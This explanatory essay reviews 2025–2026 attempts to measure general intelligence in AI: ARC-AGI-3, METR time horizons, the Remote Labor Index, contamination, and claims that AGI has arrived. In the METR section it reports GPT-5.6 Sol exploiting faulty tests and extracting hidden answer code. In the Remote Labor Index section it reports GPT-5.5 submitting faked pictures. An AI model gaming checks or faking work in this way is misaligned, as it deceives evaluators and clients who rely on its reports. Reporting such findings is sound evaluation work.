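| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, but none of them for speed or for either kind of long-term memory.

The memory storage tests, on which GPT-5 scored zero, check whether a test taker can, for example, give the gist of a film they saw earlier or keep applying a correction without a reminder. They do not measure how much data a system can hold. A language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed once training ends, so a conversation does not change them. A company can save every conversation on disk, but the model still has to find the relevant one and use it at the right moment. The zero meant that GPT-5 did not learn from its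 own experience as an employee does in the first month of a job.

This test compares GPT-5 with an idealized "well-educated adult", not with real people who were tested. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the mathematics tasks include calculus. Many graduates would lose points on these, so GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't mean it had 57% of a typical graduate's abilities.

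Adding up the points also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to penalise uneven profiles by using a family of averages:

M_p = ( (1/n) Σ sᵢ^p )^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score for ability i, as a percentage, and n is the number of abilities. When p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average, and as p falls, the weakest scores count for more. For two abilities at 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, which the formula approaches as p approaches 0, is 30%, and the harmonic mean, with p = −1, is 18%. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% instead of 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58%, the total in the figures he used.

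Fourati's idea is reasonable, because an assistant's brilliance at mathematics doesn't make up for forgetting every instruction. But the number 24 means little. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on the number he picks. His choice gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing the zero with 1% would have given about 39%.

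He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. That similarity was probably a coincidence, because a model's score on any test depends on how hard the questions are. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the same puzzles.

### Comparison with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with a large sample of real adults instead of an ideal adult. Examiners would first test the system on many tasks covering ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking. The adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the examiners would calculate the percentage of adults the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues also recommend keeping the tasks secret and having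 an independent party check both the tasks and the results.

They published this protocol in March 2026 and illustrated it with profiles of three hypothetical systems. They also warned that existing tests have large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so examiners would need new tests to draw a complete profile.

Few people would outperform the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Since most people are below the median in at least one faculty, a moderate weakness in a machine doesn't make it less general than a typical adult, though a score near zero might.

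Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies seldom disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge the drawback that better software around a model makes it seem more intelligent, much as a calculator might do for a person. This software, called a test harness, controls what information the model receives, what it stores and which tools it can use during a test.

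### Games without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, as Chollet defines it. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games that its studio wrote for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The games contain no words, digits or familiar pictures, and they are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Players have to discover how to win by experimenting, then combine what they have learned in harder levels.

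About 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games. Ten people tried each game, and the studio kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

A player's score for a level is

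S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of moves the player took and h is the number taken by a middling person among those who completed the level. A system that needs 20 moves where the person needed 10 gets (10/20)², or 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. A system that completes the first four levels with twice the human number of moves, and fails the last, scores 0.25 × 10/15, or about 17%. A low score can therefore come from a system that solved most of a game slowly.

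When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Some other companies' models from the same autumn still scored far lower, such as Grok 4.7 at 10%.

### What a player remembers between moves

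ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the private games ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

The standard harness lets the model write notes to itself but discards its private reasoning after each move. The model is then much like Turing's clerk, who leaves a note after every step and forgets everything else. The other harness keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

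Preserving Astra's reasoning improved its score more than allowing it to reason more. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and its best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol was losing its past moves as well as its past thoughts. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The engineers estimated from records of human play that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in such findings, but ARC Prize's own results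 with Astra confirm that memory makes a large difference.

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the human players could remember their thoughts between moves without writing them down, and they would surely have done worse if they had forgotten everything after each move. The 99.9% score is therefore the fairer comparison with people, while the 62.7% score also reflects how well Astra takes notes. Neither score measures whether Astra would remember a game a week later, which is closer to the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

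Harnesses can supply ideas as well as memory. With one specially designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it stayed at 0% on another. Such a score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness, so ARC Prize keeps these results off its official list.

Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected people to continue to use fewer moves even after machines could finish the games. Astra therefore needed less experience than people, as Chollet's definition requires, but this measure counts only moves, and a model can consider any number of possibilities between them. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed.

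ARC Prize said from the start, and repeated after Astra's success, that saturating the test (scoring so high that it can no longer separate the best models) would not prove that a system is AGI. The games are small worlds in which the same move always has the same effect and every level has a definite goal, conditions that few jobs share.

### Leaked answers and measures that become targets

Landgrebe and Smith object in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that high scores on such tests, known as benchmarks, are weak evidence of ability. One reason is contamination, when a test's questions or answers get into the data that developers train on. Another is Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

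SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from public projects. A model solves a problem if its repair passes the project's own tests, and the best models were scoring nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

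Memorised solutions raise the score and broken tests lower it, so nobody can tell how good the models were without repairing the problems. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that is not public, leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the difference.

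Companies can also inflate a score by choosing which results to publish. In Chatbot Arena, people vote between two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues, whom Landgrebe and Smith cite, found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and then published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and luck typically moves each score by 5 points, the best score will be about 9 points too high on average.

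Secret questions don't entirely solve the problem, as ARC Prize learned from its earlier puzzles. A developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that models had seen a lot of ARC material. When Google's Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as numbers, it used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for. ARC Prize therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the 25 public ones. That makes it harder to practise for the test, though a company could still train a model on many other unfamiliar games.

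A new test can instead understate what machines know, as Humanity's Last Exam shows. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote new questions on more than a hundred subjects, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could answer. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and reviewers cut them to 2,500. GPT-4o then scored 2.7%, partly because of the filter.

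GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports a score of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra with tools. No single person could do nearly as well across all those subjects. But the exam's creators say that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI, because the exam contains only closed questions with known answers.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that outsiders can seldom rule out contamination in a public test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks the research institute Epoch AI had recently reviewed, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. But contamination is a poor explanation of success on material that didn't exist during training. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game that came out after the model's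 training data ended. Proofs of open mathematical problems are even stronger evidence, because the training data couldn't have included answers that didn't exist yet.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks while METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly

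P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve reaches 0.8. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
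| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The two figures for Mythos Preview imply that b is about 0.8. If the curve kept its shape, the model's 99% horizon would be only about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Still, this estimate shows how much the headline number depends on the reliability required, which matters because a person who failed half of their day-long assignments would soon lose their job.

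The hours measure how long a person new to the project would need, not how long the model works. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are also more clearly defined than ordinary work, since each comes with complete instructions and a program can check the result. METR found that models do worse when people judge the work as a whole.

The method is also hard to apply when models cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the attempts in which it cheated as failures gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a sound measurement.

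By then METR was also running out of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR considers time horizons beyond 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

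The growth trend looks more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

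A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Models therefore went from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's November tests also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models marked philosophical arguments less well than people did.

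### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do whole freelance jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. For each project, human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

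The best system completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 had completed 35 of 218 projects when US export controls interrupted its test. It would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

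The comparison between models wasn't quite even, because Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the others only $50. The harness had also improved since the earlier tests. A second AI agent now played a demanding client, inspected the work and sent it back for changes.

The human standard is very high because each project compares the machine with a professional in that field, and no freelancer works in all 23. If the projects were spread evenly over the fields, someone competent in only one would complete about 4%. A score of 16% is far below the standard of a group of specialists, but the median adult might not reach it either.

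The organisers tried using AI judges to save money, but the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. The length of a project was also a poor guide to how hard it was for AI, so we can't infer from METR's horizons for programming how long an animation project a machine could finish.

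Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it uses for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. After another round in November with newer models, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one institute are a small sample, but AI companies are unlikely to have prepared their models for them.

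The gap between the 65% and the 16% in the Remote Labor Index may be smaller than it looks. Epoch gives partial credit, whereas a client accepts or rejects a whole project. If a project had five separate requirements and a system met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all five only about 12% of the time.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are in practice. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with older ones rather than with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and companies sometimes train models specifically for the tests.

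### Robots

Physical work is outside some definitions of AGI, but it matters a lot under a definition that covers most human jobs.

General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every system built specifically to control robots. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months.

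This is surprising given Moravec's paradox, because models that learned largely from text now outperform specialised robot software at the kind of skill Moravec thought hardest for machines. But Playground's index compares systems with one another, not with people. The robots are still slow, and most of the tasks for real robots remain unsolved, though few of them would be difficult for an adult.

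### The jagged profile

A system has what researchers call a jagged profile when it is far better than people in some areas and far worse in others. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, according to results collected by AGI Society. Most adults would score about zero on the mathematics but could do at least some of the computer tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work.

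The unevenness remains even among similar tasks of about the same length. METR looked at programming tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% horizon is an average across tasks rather than the chance of success on each one.

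In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize offers the explanation that companies can automate a kind of work when the model already knows a lot about it and each answer can be checked exactly during training. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. The models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks also fit this explanation, because nobody has an exact test for a good research idea. ARC Prize also said that models, unlike people, reason well only about subjects they have knowledge of, and it treated this limitation as a key reason why models fall short of AGI.

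Its own games have since weakened that argument. They give players almost no chance to use specialised knowledge, and within six months Astra was learning them in fewer moves than people. Models can evidently reason about unfamiliar things, at least when the rules are fixed and it is clear when they have succeeded.

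## Claims that human-level AI already exists, and what experts think

If human-level AGI already exists, every argument that it is impossible contains a mistake. Several people said in 2026 that it did exist, including four professors writing in *Nature*, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Only the professors gave a detailed argument.

### The argument in *Nature*

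Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and argue that the best large language models already met it in February 2026. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes their main principle in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: we infer that other people understand something from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. They would judge machines in the same way. They add that a machine needn't be infallible or master every subject, because no person meets that standard.

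They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university, UC San Diego:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

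Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They didn't think general intelligence required the third, since very few people reach it.

The best-known evidence for the first tier comes from an experiment that other researchers at the same university reported in March 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when it wasn't. The result shows how little judges can learn from a five-minute chat, as well as how well the model can talk.

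### World models, bodies and goals

Much of the article answers objections, including the claim that language models have no internal model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to work out what would happen if circumstances were different, such as whether a glass would break if it fell on a cushion. The philosopher Ali Hasan points out on Daily Nous that this reply conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, but correct answers are enough under a definition based on performance.

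Later evidence also favours Chen and colleagues here. When GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote itself compact symbolic notes on each game's state and what each control did. Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this extraordinarily vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), although he said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

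Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They consider the demand for a body a bias in favour of humans. The philosopher Daniel Story finds this odd, because their own definition is based on what humans can do, and humans control their limbs. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the reply misses the point, because a body matters as a source of feedback from the world. That is a better objection, but a program can get some feedback without a body, as when a coding agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again.

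The hardest objection is that language models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. Chen and colleagues concede this and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, replies that the comparison leaves out what makes intelligence general. In an unfamiliar situation nobody has specified the task, so someone has to work out what is worth doing, and if the user always does that, part of the intelligence is the user's.

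This objection also matters for performance, because an employee who never noticed a problem until someone pointed it out would be a poor manager. But the objection doesn't show that machines can't set goals. Another contributor to the same discussion notes that companies have a reason to keep machines from doing so, because they want predictable products, and that some researchers have already built agents that choose their own goals.

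On the speed of learning, Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They are right about the chess, but under Chollet's definition the nine-year difference is a difference in intelligence. Their reply therefore works only for readers who already prefer a definition based on what a system can do.

### Whether the definition begs the question

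The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the whole approach. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three complaints about the definition:

- It is circular, because a "cognitive" task is usually understood as one that requires intelligence.
- It is too broad, because it also covers mere imitations of intelligence. He compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would make fool's gold count as gold.
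- It mistakes the effects of intelligence for intelligence itself, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another.

Examiners can easily remove the circularity by listing tasks, such as translating a letter or planning a journey, without calling them cognitive. The comparison with gold supports Feser less than it seems to. Gold is almost four times as dense as fool's gold, so people can tell them apart by weighing them, but Feser names no task that real intelligence can do and an imitation can't. He also accepts that more data and better algorithms would make the imitation more convincing. He and Chen could therefore agree about everything a machine will ever do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

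Feser thinks evidence is irrelevant, because computers work on the physical form of symbols and not on their meaning. He compares AI researchers to stage magicians, whose methods could never produce real magic however impressive the show. The comparison fails for many kinds of mental work, because a valid proof is a real proof even when a program produces it, whereas a magician only appears to saw someone in half. Feser may still be right that the program doesn't grasp what the proof means, which is the same question Searle raised.

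The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, begins with a look-up table, as Block did. His more useful argument is that good answers are evidence of intelligence in a person, but much weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce good answers. He compares this to judging apples in a grocery shop. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but they would be foolish to trust that glance if they knew that a large industry was making imitation apples.

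This matters even to someone who cares only about performance. If a person can solve physics problems, we can safely assume that she can also follow a film and remember yesterday's meeting, because these abilities normally come together in people. They often don't in machines, as GPT-5's jagged profile showed. Chen and colleagues are right that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than machines now provide, but we already know a great deal about what people who pass one test can usually do in others. A machine has to be tested on a much wider range of abilities.

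Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that Chen and colleagues confuse test scores with the flexibility that "AGI" originally meant. They note that psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen, yet nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. The paper also cites a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, only the people became less confident.

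They present these examples as a warning against judging by behaviour. Both could equally be reasons to observe more behaviour, since pigeons fail almost any other test of reasoning and the models' overconfidence showed up in their answers.

Brian Leiter, the philosopher and legal scholar who runs Leiter Reports, gives a more specific reason for doubt. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. A model that learns from those opinions therefore decides cases more like a law student. Someone in the discussion answered that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Most educated adults share this limitation, since few of them know how appeal judges really think.

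Some philosophers agreed with Chen and colleagues. Martin Peterson found the article fairly convincing, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that its conclusion had been true for more than two years. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosopher's blog, criticizes the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mixed collection of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This answer fits the test results from 2025 and 2026 better than a plain yes or no.

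### Proofs of open problems

In February 2026 the superhuman tier still looked distant. One contributor to Leiter Reports argued that language models can fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them, and saw no reason to expect an original proof from one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledged that models had solved a few of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but replied that the solutions recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. This was a fair description of the early results, since researchers who had solved several of these problems with AI wrote that the right expert could have solved any of them easily.

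That description soon went out of date. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous 1946 conjecture by Erdős, The Decoder reported. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with one-unit sides give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a suitable rhombus gives five. Erdős thought that for large n the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he thought possible, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

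By July someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture gave a simple condition under which one set of polynomial formulas could always be undone by another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify and that brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

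The result that drew most attention concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures how sticky the fluid is, and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The first equation describes how the velocity changes, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Its rules allowed an answer in either direction, including an example of a smooth outside force driving the speed to infinity.

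On September 8 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. According to AGI Society, the agents ran on an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra then translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. Such a check confirms that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

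How much people contributed varies from case to case. The agents worked out the Navier–Stokes proof themselves, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with a lot of help from AI, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite without any outside force. At Google DeepMind the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. People and AI systems also worked together to produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

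Machines are therefore capable of mathematical insight, if insight means finding the ideas that settle a problem on which experts have been stuck for decades. Before 2026, only one of the seven Clay Institute prize problems had a solution, which Grigori Perelman published in 2002 and 2003. In mathematics, at least, machines have reached the superhuman tier. This does not directly refute Lucas's Gödel argument, which concerns only a machine's own Gödel sentence.

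However, people had posed these problems, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis regards posing problems as harder than solving them. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports him saying in January that an AI would have to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures to match human intelligence. A proof also doesn't show whether the system that found it could run a shop or remember a conversation.

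It is also hard to say which system has the ability. In February, a contributor to Leiter Reports asked whether the "it" in "is it intelligent?" refers to a model, one conversation with a model, or a whole series of versions. The Navier–Stokes proof makes this a practical question. As AGI Society points out, the combined achievements of several systems are not evidence that any one of them, such as Astra, can do it all.

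### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released Astra five days before it published that proof. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived."

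Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and has another 400,000 coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. Commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but a bigger problem is that, as AGI Society observed, neither man gave a definition or a test, so nobody can check the claim.

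AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Its list also includes Wozniak's coffee test and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. Astra did well on several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on others. AGI Society also concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

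Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Even one such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability. It would hardly matter under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers only most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to the charter's definition because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

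### A bet on ten tasks

Marcus answered Huang with a test he had agreed on in advance. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and leave the verdict to a panel of judges. In shortened form, the AI must:

1. watch a new film, follow its plot and summarise it accurately;
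2. read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
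8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On money alone, the bet is fair to Brundage only if his chance of winning is at least 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

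The test mixes very different standards. Most adults could follow a film, but hardly anyone could do tasks 7, 8 or 9. A system that did everything else would complete seven tasks, one too few for Brundage to win, so he needs at least one achievement of prize-winning quality. A machine could therefore match the median adult in every respect and still fail. The terms also refer to "AI systems" in the plural. Read literally, they might let several specialised programs pass the test together, which would be weak evidence of generality.

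*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The clearest progress since then is on the tenth task. Computer-checked versions of a few celebrated proofs appeared in 2026, but the task requires a system that can convert any proof. Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games is relevant to the fourth task, but commercial video games are larger and often need quick reactions. The Navier–Stokes proof might count towards the ninth if the judges accept mathematics as science. High average accuracy isn't enough for the third and fifth tasks, because a single error, such as an invented court case in a legal brief, can ruin the result.

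### What researchers expect

Researchers have been surveyed about human-level AI for many years, usually about when it will arrive. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts later ran three much larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving.

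| Survey | Replies | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |

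The estimate moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the twelve months after ChatGPT came out. It also depends heavily on wording. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the estimate for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Such a large gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate.

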